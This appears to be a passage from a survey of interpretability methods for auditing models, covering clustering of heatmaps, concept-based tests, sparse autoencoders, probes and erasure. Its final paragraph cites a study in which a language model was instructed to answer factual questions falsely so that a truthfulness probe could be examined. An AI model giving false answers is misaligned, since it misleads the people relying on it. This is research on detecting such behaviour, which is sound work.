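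Tinauer and colleagues then turned the scans into pure black and white, which removes the contrast between grey and white matter but keeps the shape of the brain. Networks trained on skull-stripped black-and-white scans were still 78% to 82% accurate, depending on the brightness threshold. Their LRP heatmaps also resembled those of the network trained on ordinary skull-stripped scans, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.58. For networks trained on scans that still included the skull, the correlations were only 0.08 to 0.23. The researchers concluded that the networks relied on the brain's outline, which skull-stripping had introduced as a cue. They also used spectral clustering to compare the heatmaps and study misclassified scans.

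The accuracy results alone cannot establish that the original network used the brain's outline, because each type of scan had its own trained network. They show that the outline contains enough information for a similar accuracy, while the evidence that the original network relied on it comes from the heatmaps. It is also unclear how much of this reliance is a shortcut, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so a change in the outline can be a sign of illness.

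### When the answer is known in advance

Delzer and Bender gave SpRAy a harder test in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They trained models on datasets with a known shortcut, so they could compare SpRAy's groups with the correct ones. Most of the datasets had 1,000 images in two equal classes. In the symmetric version, 490 images of each class had that class's usual cue and ten had the opposite one. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly between the two cues and the other had ten exceptions. The heatmaps came from concept relevance propagation, a method related to LRP that traces relevance through selected units inside the network.

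The table shows how many images SpRAy placed in each rare group and how many of those belonged there. Each rare group had ten true members.

| Task | Cue | Symmetric version (two rare groups) | Asymmetric version (one rare group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background | 10 of 10 right; 9 of 11 right | 9 of 9 right |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 6 of 30 right; 7 of 12 right | No usable labels |
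| Healthy tissue or cancer | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment | No usable labels; 8 of 11 right | 9 of 11 right |
| Blond or not | Gender | No usable labels | No usable labels |

SpRAy was almost perfect for the simple brightness cue and much worse for most of the others. The worst usable result was for people who were not smiling but had a bold watermark, where only 20% of the labels were right. This group would still help an auditor, because its 30 images included six of the ten with that combination, while 30 random images from the class would include fewer than one on average. But the group is three times too large, so its size is a poor estimate of how common the combination is.

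Even in the tissue dataset's evenly split class, where neither group was rare, SpRAy's labels were right for only 71% of one group and 65% of the other. On a real set of microscope images of ovarian follicles, where size was the misleading cue, accuracy in the four groups ranged from 63% to 97%.

Even these results needed a lot of human help. Only one of the four automatic clustering algorithms that Delzer and Bender tried ever produced usable labels, and it did so only occasionally. They usually had to draw the groups by hand on two-dimensional maps of the heatmaps. One mapping method tended to break the majority into several pieces, which could mislead someone who does not know how many strategies to expect. They also had to try different layers of the network. A middle layer worked best for background brightness, and layers near the output worked best for the other cues. How clear the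 heatmaps looked did not reliably predict how good the groups would be.

Delzer and Bender knew which cue they were looking for, so they could recognise a good result. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could have found the same groups. An auditor looking for an unknown shortcut will therefore probably get worse results than those in the table.

Some groups reflected cues the researchers had not planted. In the tissue images, SpRAy picked out a few pictures with a black bar across them, all from the same class. In the blond dataset, it often sorted faces by background colour. These could be real shortcuts that arose by chance when the researchers selected the images. Delzer and Bender had no labels for these cues and did not test them. Such groups might be the most valuable finding in an audit, but the auditor would have to change the bar or the background to learn whether the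 model depends on it.

The failures are strong evidence that a model can depend on a shortcut even when an auditor finds no distinct group of explanations. On the asymmetric watermark dataset, SpRAy gave no usable labels, even though the model got only 1% of test images right in its worst combination of smile and watermark. One likely reason is that every picture had a watermark and only its opacity varied. The model could use the watermark on all of them, so no group of heatmaps would have a distinctive location.

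Grouping saves reading time, but it also makes rare strategies harder to detect in a limited sample. If $k=6$, a group needs at least seven members to separate completely. For a random sample of 500 images from a class to contain seven with 95% probability, the strategy must affect about 2.4% of the population. By the rule of three, 0.6% would be enough for a reviewer who recognised the strategy from a single heatmap.

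### Other ways to group explanations

SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, so it is sensitive to where a cue appears. For tabular data, where a column means the same thing in every case, an auditor can instead compare how the features rank in importance. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) does this with global attribution mapping (GAM). GAM turns each attribution into a weighted ranking of the features, measures the distance between rankings, and divides the cases into a chosen number of groups. It represents each group by an actual explanation from the middle of the group and reports the group's share of the cases. If the cases are a random sample, this share estimates how often the model produces that kind of explanation.

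GAM tends to miss small groups if the auditor asks for too few groups. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 explanations fall into two equal halves 0.1 apart, and the other ten lie 0.9 away from both. GAM minimises the total distance from every explanation to its nearest representative. With two representatives, placing one in each half gives a total of $10 \times 0.9 = 9$, while placing one in a single half and the other among the ten unusual explanations gives $495 \times 0.1 = 49.5$. GAM would therefore split the ordinary explanations into two groups and put the unusual ones in with them. The unusual ones would get their own group only if the auditor asked for three.

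Hinns and Martens's scores for named parts of an image form a segment attribution table, with a row for each image and a column for each part. Because each column represents a part regardless of its position, tags in portrait and landscape photographs would fall in the same "watermark" column, and the auditor would see one shortcut where SpRAy produced two groups. She can also sort the table by that column to find the affected images. But the table only covers parts that someone has listed, and few people would have thought to list "padding" for an aeroplane photograph.

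ExplainReduce, a method from Seppäläinen and colleagues, keeps a few local explanations to represent the whole model. It groups cases by what an explanation can predict, so two explanations with different scores can replace each other if they make the same predictions. This suits an auditor who wants a short description of the model's behaviour.

However, an explanation can match the model's output for the wrong reason. In the invented loan model, a small change to the details of an applicant who earns £60,000 doesn't affect the decision, so the local explanation could simply be "approve". For an applicant who earns £20,000, it could be "refuse". Together, these two explanations match every decision the model makes, so coverage would be perfect, although neither mentions postcode, which decides the outcome for a quarter of applicants. This problem is less likely when the output is a detailed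 score. With yes-or-no decisions, the auditor should check that each explanation also predicts what happens when she changes an applicant's details.

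## Finding the concepts a model uses across many examples

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not what the model recognised there. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The heatmap marks the influential pixels but doesn't explain the mistake. The paper's method suggested that the network had recognised dirt, which often appears in photographs of shovels, and ski trousers, which people often wear to clear snow. SpRAy, which sorts heatmaps, has the same limitation because it compares only where the relevance falls.

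A *concept* is a property, such as stripes or a watermark, that people can recognise and a model may represent internally. Methods for finding concepts examine a network's *activations*, the numbers its intermediate layers compute from an input.

### Testing a concept chosen in advance

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). To find out whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" output, the auditor collects some pictures of striped things and some random pictures, then proceeds as follows:

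1. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer $l$.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The vector at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept activation vector $v_C$.
3. For each zebra photograph $x$, measure how fast the "zebra" score changes when the activations $f_l(x)$ move a tiny step in that direction:

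$$S_C(x) = \nabla h\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C,$$

where $h$ is the rest of the network, which turns the activations into the score.

4. Calculate the share of zebra photographs $X_k$ for which this sensitivity is positive:

$$\text{TCAV}_C = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : S_C(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|}.$$

Each sensitivity is a local explanation of one photograph, in terms of a concept instead of pixels. The count in the last step combines these sensitivities into the TCAV score, a global measure much like an average of SHAP values. But SHAP values are usually averaged by absolute size, while the TCAV score uses only the sign of each sensitivity. Four invented concepts, tested on 100 zebra photographs, show the effect of this difference.

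| Concept | Sensitivity of the "zebra" score | TCAV score | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | +2 on all 100 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Grass | +0.01 on all 100 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Fence | +0.01 on 90, −3 on 10 | 0.90 | −0.29 |
| Watermark | +5 on 20, −0.01 on 80 | 0.20 | 0.99 |

Grass gets the same perfect score as stripes, although its effect is 200 times smaller. The watermark's score of 0.2 suggests that it counts against "zebra", even though the network responds to it strongly on a fifth of the photographs. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version of TCAV that averages the sensitivities instead of counting the positive ones. The average would reveal the watermark's effect, but large effects in opposite directions could cancel out. An auditor can avoid both problems by plotting the individual sensitivities.

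TCAV calculates a sensitivity for every photograph in the class, including those that do not contain the concept, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that the concept contributed to 90% of the outputs. Each sensitivity is also a gradient, so it measures only the effect of tiny changes.

Even a random set of pictures produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore train the linear classifier many times, typically 500, with a different set of random pictures for contrast each time. They then test whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, and reject the concept if it does not. In one layer of a widely used network, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test. A concept can pass without being important. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 across 500 runs, an average of 0.53 is enough to pass.

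The test also doesn't establish that the direction matches the concept's name. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because the CEO photographs included suits and ties. A direction captures whatever the examples share and the contrasting pictures lack. If an auditor used tagged horse photographs as her examples of "source tag" and random pictures as the contrast, the direction would partly represent horses. She could avoid this by contrasting tagged with untagged horses, as in relative TCAV, a variant that compares two chosen sets.

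Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks whose reliance on a concept they could measure directly. They added captions to photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers to make four training sets, which differed in how often the captions were wrong, and trained a network on each. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions to see how much each relied on the picture. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, reliance on the picture increased as the captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the picture. Fifty online workers then looked at heatmaps from two of the networks and rated how important the picture and the caption were. They correctly identified which mattered more 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when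 they were right.

TCAV helped explain why a network that graded diabetic eye disease often rated mild cases as moderate. For the mild grade, TCAV gave a relatively high score to a sign more typical of moderate disease. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would want the model to give that sign less weight.

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of, so, as Anders and colleagues point out, it can't search for unknown shortcuts. They used concept vectors to check whether a network was sensitive to shortcuts that SpRAy had suggested, and to reduce its reliance on them. Computing these vectors is no longer much of an obstacle, since *FastCAV* (2025) finds them more quickly and leads to similar conclusions.

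### Discovering concepts from pieces of images

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, removed the need for a list. Their method, ACE, examines one class at a time:

1. Cut 50 images of the class into segments at three levels of detail, with about 15, 50 and 80 segments per image.
2. Enlarge each segment to the size of a full image, run it through the network and record its activations at a late layer.
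3. Sort the segments into 25 clusters by their activations. Keep the 40 segments closest to the centre of each cluster, and discard clusters that are too rare.
4. Treat each remaining cluster as a set of examples of one concept, and calculate its TCAV score.

Step 3 turns segments of single images into a claim about the class, and it can remove a shortcut in the process. It keeps a cluster if the segments come from more than half of the images, if there are more than 50 segments from more than a quarter of the images, or if there are more than 100 segments in all. About 20% of the PASCAL VOC horse photographs carry a source tag, so a sample of 50 would include about ten of them. To be kept, a cluster of tags would need an average of more than ten segments per tagged photograph, which a small tag is unlikely to produce. The filter makes the remaining concepts more typical of the class, but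 an auditor looking for shortcuts should examine the discarded clusters too.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes. To test whether the concepts were coherent, they asked 30 people to find the odd one out among six pictures. The participants were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for concepts labelled by hand. On 1,000 other images, removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. For "basketball", the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training images of the class that the researchers checked.

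People may not agree on a name for a concept even when it is coherent. When participants described each concept in one word, an average of 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. ACE can also split what people would consider one concept into several, as it did with wavy, calm and shiny water.

ACE assigns each segment to a single cluster, even if the segment shows both snow and fur. CRAFT, the method that Fel and colleagues developed, allows mixtures. It takes random crops from images that the network assigns to a class, whatever their true label, so the network's mistakes remain in the sample. The activations of $n$ crops form a matrix $A$ with a row for each crop, which CRAFT approximates as a product of two smaller matrices without negative entries:

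$$A \approx UW^{\top}.$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept's direction, and each row of $U$ gives how much of each concept one crop contains. Suppose "snow" has the direction $(0,1,1)$ and "fur" has $(1,1,0)$. A crop with activations $(2,5,3)$ then contains 3 units of snow and 2 of fur. Because the same directions have to fit all the crops, they describe the class, while the amounts describe single crops.

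To find out which concepts affect the output, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of the variation in the output $Y$ that would remain, on average, if all the other multipliers were fixed:

$$S_i^T = \frac{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

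where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for the multipliers of all the other concepts. If $Y = 3M_1 + M_2$, the two indices are 0.9 and 0.1, while TCAV would give both concepts a score of 1. If $Y = M_1M_2$, each concept has an index of 4/7, and the indices add up to more than 1 because both concepts get credit for the interaction. But the index does not show direction. It would still be 0.9 for the first concept if $Y = -3M_1 + M_2$.

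Fel and colleagues tested whether explanations helped people predict a network's output on new images. Participants studied a few images with the network's predictions and explanations, then made their own predictions in three sessions. On the task of telling huskies from wolves, those who saw CRAFT's explanations were right 94% of the time on average, compared with 62% for people who saw none. The ratio of these figures, 1.53, was higher than for the best heatmap method (1.34) or ACE (1.15). Without maps of where the concepts appeared in each image, CRAFT scored 1.38, so people benefited from having both the general and the local explanation.

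CRAFT scored barely higher than the best heatmap for classifying fossil leaves (1.15 against 1.13). It scored 0.87 for telling red foxes from kit foxes, meaning people did worse with the explanations than without them. The method seems most useful when the model's strategy relies on something people can easily recognise, like snow, and less useful when it relies on subtle differences.

If a concept is hard to interpret, CRAFT can take the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and repeat the factorisation at an earlier layer. In an odd-one-out test, this raised non-experts' accuracy from 61% to 67%. Machine-learning experts' accuracy rose from 70% to 75%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

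### Tracing relevance through single units

Another approach is to treat each of the network's own units as a possible concept. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) extended LRP, which divides a network's output into relevance scores for its units and finally for the pixels. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) passes back only the relevance that flows through a chosen unit. The resulting heatmap shows where that unit's evidence came from, and the sum of its scores shows how much the unit contributed to the output.

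To learn what a unit represents, researchers usually look at the images that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues instead look at the images for which the unit is most relevant to the output. The two methods can lead to different interpretations. For a group of units that responded to a watermark on a photograph of a safe, the most activating images suggested white strokes, while the most relevant ones suggested written characters.

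The researchers then searched for other classes where one of these units was relevant. The unit helped the network recognise watermarked pictures of whistles, mops, screws and can openers, among others, so the shortcut extended well beyond the class where they found it. The same unit also responded to a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, which are valid evidence for those labels. The name "watermark detector" would therefore fit the unit in only some classes.

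In a user study, participants saw explanations of two classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a black border around the image. With CRP, they recognised the border's influence 89% of the time when it was present and correctly ruled it out 73% of the time when it was not. With Grad-CAM, the best of the four heatmap methods tested, the figures were 75% and 53%. Participants who saw integrated gradients did little better than guessing, yet reported the highest confidence. All participants knew they were being asked about the border, so the study did not test whether CRP helps people discover an unknown shortcut.

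CRP's scores still explain one prediction at a time. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, turn them into a description of a class with prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX). For every training image of class $k$, they list the relevance of each unit in one layer as a vector $\nu$. They then model these vectors as a mixture of several clouds of points:

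$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k\,\mathcal{N}\big(\nu;\,\mu_i^k, \Sigma_i^k\big).$$

Each cloud has a centre $\mu_i^k$, a shape $\Sigma_i^k$ and a weight $\lambda_i^k$, and the weights add up to 1. The centre is a *prototype*, a typical combination of concepts for that class. If the images are a random sample, the weight estimates how common the combination is. For a new image, the difference $\nu - \mu_i^k$ shows which concepts the network used more or less than usual. The vectors record which units were relevant but not where in the image the evidence was, so PCX should be less likely than SpRAy to separate the same tag in portrait and landscape photographs.

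In the ImageNet class "carton", the most relevant concept in the prototype was a faint watermark covering the whole picture. An auditor who looked only for unusual predictions would have missed it. The outliers revealed a different shortcut in a cluster of photographs of cats sitting in cartons, where the network used features of the cats as evidence for "carton". When the researchers allowed more prototypes, this cluster got its own prototype.

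Dreyer and colleagues also tested how well prototypes separate known groups. They mixed images from eight related animal classes, fitted eight prototypes and checked whether new images matched the right one. Across three networks, 56%, 67% and 71% of images did so when the prototypes were based on relevance scores, compared with 25%, 42% and 36% when they were based on average activations. Relevance scores clearly worked better, but 29% to 44% of images still matched the wrong prototype, even though the researchers knew how many groups to look for. An auditor would have to choose the number of prototypes, and prototypes become less stable as that number grows.

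### Rules made of named parts

An auditor has to name prototypes and clusters, but Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, start with named parts of objects. People label these parts, such as a bird's head, wings and beak, in a small set of images, and software copies the labels to similar images by matching the network's internal features.

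For each image, the method then searches for minimal sets of regions that preserve at least 90% of the class score when everything else is blurred. An image can have several such sets. Replacing the regions with their names gives combinations like "head, wing and beak". An algorithm picks the combination that explains the most images, then the one that explains the most of those left over, and so on. This turns the local explanations into a list of rules, and Rathore and Tadepalli measure how many new images each rule covers.

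Each image counts only towards the first rule that fits it, so a rule further down the list may hold for many more images than its share includes. The software also makes labelling errors. Across 158 categories, it labelled an average of 84% of segments correctly. If its errors were independent, all three labels in a three-part rule would be right only about 60% of the time.

The choice of parts matters even more in an audit. Rathore and Tadepalli also produced rules about how parts are arranged, such as a head above a body. They left the background out of these rules because they considered it uninformative, which reduced the share of images the rules covered. An audit should include the background because a model can depend on it, as with the snow behind a husky or the water around a boat.

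### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody could list in advance all the concepts a large language model might represent. Sparse autoencoders have become the dominant tool for this problem, according to *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026). A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations $a(x)$ from a large set of features:

$$a(x) \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

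Here $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is its strength on input $x$. Most features have zero strength on any one input. CRAFT also writes activations as a sum of concepts, but it uses far fewer concepts than there are activations, while a sparse autoencoder usually has many more. *DECODE* (2026) gives a typical range of 16,384 to 262,144 features.

The features active on one input describe how the network represents that input. To make a global claim about a feature, researchers collect many inputs that activate it, look for a common theme and name the feature after that theme. Even if the name is correct, they need an intervention to show that the model's output depends on the feature.

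Ideally, each feature represents one concept, but two common faults make it hard to count how often a concept occurs. In *feature splitting*, several features share one concept. In *feature absorption*, a feature appears to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions, where a different feature activates instead. For example, a "watermark" feature might not activate on watermarked pictures of lorries because a "lorry" feature activates in its place. An auditor who counted the images that activate the "watermark" feature would underestimate how common watermarks are and miss every watermark on a lorry picture.

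A label may also fit many features. *Descriptive Collision* calls this a collision and points out that a label can describe a feature correctly without identifying it. A report that "the feature for legal language" was active would therefore be ambiguous unless it also gave the feature's number.

### The naming problem

Researchers usually name a feature after looking at the examples that activate it most, but these examples can be badly misleading. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied Google's language model BERT using 624,712 sentences from four datasets. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most strongly activated unit 221 were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, the most activating sentences described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking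 out objects such as a document or a business card. Someone who looked at only one dataset would have formed a clear, consistent and probably wrong idea of what the unit represents.

The researchers then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether each set contained the most activating sentences or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for individual units, compared with 14% of the random sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary combinations of units. A clear pattern is therefore weak evidence that a direction has a special role in the network. On average, each unit showed 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

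Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT represents sentences. Similar sentences have representations that lie close together, so the ones furthest along almost any direction are likely to resemble each other. The four datasets also occupy largely separate regions, so the furthest sentences in one dataset may be nowhere near those in another.

Some directions have a consistent meaning within a dataset. For 27% of the word-unit pairs tested in the novels, the word became steadily more or less common as the unit's activation rose. In one of the Wikipedia datasets, 23% of pairs showed a steady trend, but only 7% showed one in both datasets. About 6% would do so by chance if the trends in the two datasets were unrelated.

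One remedy is to choose examples from the whole range of activations instead of just the top. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that this significantly improved the scores of labels written by a language model. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) explains that using only the top examples makes labels too narrow, while drawing examples regardless of strength makes them too broad. Drawing equally from several bands of activation strength works better. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the range. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also includes documents on which the feature is inactive. However, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) still gives the labelling model only the ten strongest sentences.

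Sampling the full range of activations helps with labels that are too narrow, but all the examples still come from the same dataset. A unit could get one good label from Quora and a different one from novels, which is the problem Bolukbasi and colleagues found. They recommend testing each interpretation on several datasets. For an audit, one of these should be a sample from the population that the global claim covers.

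Another remedy is to score the label by how well it predicts the feature's activations. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes the original procedure, in which one language model writes a label and then uses it to predict how strongly the feature will respond to new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. In *detection*, a faster method, the model predicts only whether a passage activates the feature at all. In *fuzzing*, it predicts whether the highlighted words in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports that combining detection and fuzzing takes about a seventeenth of the original procedure's running time, and that the two sets of scores correlate at 0.61. The scores agree in general, but could easily rank two particular labels differently.

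For images, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) asks a language model which of two pictures activates a feature more, using 1,000 features and five pairs for each. It tests explanations that include reconstructed images with the feature made stronger or weaker, in addition to the top examples. Before choosing the features, it removes those that respond more strongly to backgrounds. The excluded features could include the shortcuts an auditor most needs to find, although removing them may make sense for comparing explanations of objects.

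Prediction scores can expose a label that is plainly wrong, but a high score is harder to interpret. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* reports that features from an untrained sparse autoencoder scored only 0.55 for fuzzing and 0.54 for detection, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Low scores can therefore reveal an untrained autoencoder, but not necessarily an untrained network. *Descriptive Collision* cites earlier work in which sparse autoencoders got similar scores whether they were trained on real language models or randomly initialised ones. So a feature can have an accurate label even if the network has learned nothing.

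*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* concludes that most of the variation in scores comes from choices in the labelling procedure. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) therefore proposes testing the examples directly, without a label. In its intruder test, someone has to find the one passage that doesn't activate the feature among several that do. This shows whether the activating passages have something in common, but the auditor still needs a label to tell a regulator what the feature represents.

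A label that scores well can still predict activity poorly in ordinary text, because test sets usually contain about as many active as inactive passages. Suppose a feature is active on one passage in 1,000, and its label gives the right answer for 90% of active and 95% of inactive passages, for an average accuracy of 92.5%. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, the label would fit 90 of the 100 active ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 inactive ones, so the feature would be active on fewer than 2% of the passages that fit the label. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* makes the test harder by adding inactive passages on which a similar feature is active. An auditor can also draw passages at random from the population she is auditing and count how many of those that fit the label activate the feature.

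## Testing a suspected dependence with probes and interventions

Heatmaps, clusters and concept scores can lead an auditor to suspect that a model relies on a particular property, such as a source tag or a postcode. To check whether the model represents that property internally, she can train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the property from the model's activations. She can also use an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the input or the activations, to see whether the output changes. Only an intervention can establish dependence, but a probe can help her decide where to intervene.

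### What a probe can read

To train a probe, the auditor needs inputs labelled with the property, such as sentences labelled by the tense of their main verb. She runs them through the model, records the activations at one layer, and fits the probe to predict the label from the activations, leaving the model unchanged. She then measures the probe's accuracy on other inputs and compares it with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. TCAV uses the same kind of classifier to find a concept's direction.

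A probe can be accurate because it has learned the task itself, with little help from the model. To measure this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a *control task*. Hewitt and Liang probed the language model ELMo for 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word appeared. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

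| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large network could have memorised most of its answers. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one seems to represent a property best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

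The control task should match whatever easy cue the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting one of a language model's intermediate states will succeed. States from early in the chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from a state's position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.

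*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can account for success on random tags. Each tag depends on the word's identity, which a good representation of a sentence usually includes. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to doubt a probe's result, but it does not prove that the model fails to represent the property.

Even a selective probe can find information that the model never uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still predicted tense from one of these models with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came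 from pretrained word representations. When the researchers trained models on ordinary data without these representations, the probes' accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 63%. Similarly, a probe might predict an applicant's age from a credit model that doesn't use age, because other inputs correlate with it.

If a good probe does no better than guessing, later layers probably can't use the property either. But this holds only for the layer the auditor tested and for information in a form the probe can read. A linear probe would miss a property that the model encodes nonlinearly.

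A further problem arises when an auditor uses a probe to choose where to intervene. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that the most accurate probe can point in a direction that hardly affects the output. They divide the activations into uncorrelated directions and calculate the weight that a linear regression probe gives to each one:

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}.$$

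Here cov is the direction's covariance with the property, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights. Suppose one direction has a covariance of 1 and a variance of 4, while another has a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.25 and 10, so the nearly constant direction dominates the probe's weights. If $\lambda/n$ is 0.1, the weights become 0.24 and 0.01.

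Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, using the birth years of 8,000 people. They replaced one person's activation along the probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether the model then predicted the second person's decade of birth. The probe without a penalty had the lowest error in reading birth years (0.07 against 0.25), but replacing the activation along its direction left the model's error at 13.7, the same as without the replacement. With a suitable penalty, the error fell to 7.1. A direction trained specifically to change the output lowered it to 6.4.

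They measured the probes' errors on the same people they had used for fitting, so some of the first probe's accuracy was probably overfitting. However, the same thing happened in a toy model whose data contained every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. An auditor who edits activations along a probe's direction and sees no effect may therefore have a bad probe, and should not conclude that the model ignores the property. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty that makes the intervention work best. The auditor should then measure the effect on fresh examples, because choosing the penalty this way favours large effects.

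### Erasing a property from the activations

*Amnesic probing* tests whether a model uses a property by erasing it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied the method to BERT's word predictions. They trained a linear probe for the property and removed the directions it used from the activations. For a single direction $w$ of length 1, this means replacing the activations $h$ with

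$$h' = h - (w\cdot h)\,w.$$

They then trained a new probe on what remained, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe did meaningfully better than guessing the most common label. Finally, they ran the rest of the model on the edited activations. Before the edits, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, because in this version of the test the input included the word itself.

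| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Word accuracy after erasing the property | Word accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

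Erasing part-of-speech information damaged BERT's predictions far more than removing random directions did, which is good evidence that the predictions depend on something in the erased directions. A probe could identify phrase starts with 85% accuracy, but erasing that information did not harm the predictions. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy was not significantly correlated with the damage from erasure.

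Removing random directions is an essential control because any large edit can damage a model. To erase grammatical relations, the researchers had to remove 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's activations, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. The evidence that BERT depends on grammatical relations is therefore weak. In another control, they gave the model the correct labels for the erased property and retrained its final step. If accuracy at predicting words recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage. Accuracy recovered fully for 12-class part-of-speech labels but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, which suggests that the edit had also removed other information.

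Later methods erase less than the original procedure. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a way to remove all linearly readable information about a property in a single calculation, and reports that the original procedure had removed hundreds of directions without fully erasing information about parts of speech. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that random removal did more damage than the original procedure in two out of three cases. This did not happen with LEACE or with mean projection, a simpler alternative, so either of these newer methods is a better choice for an audit.

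When erasure does little damage, the result is harder to interpret, because erasure removes only what a linear probe can read and later layers may reconstruct the property from what is left. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at any of BERT's first seven layers, probes at later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. The result also depends on whether the word BERT has to predict is hidden. When it was hidden, erasing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with about 0.3 for erasing random directions.

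Auditors can also erase individual features from a sparse autoencoder. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B, a language model they had instructed to answer factual questions incorrectly. They ranked the features by how closely each matched the probe's direction, and separately by how strongly each affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 7 features appeared in the top 50 of both rankings. Erasing features that ranked high in both flipped up to 27% of answers. Erasing the same number of features that ranked high only for matching the probe flipped 6%, and erasing random features flipped 1%.

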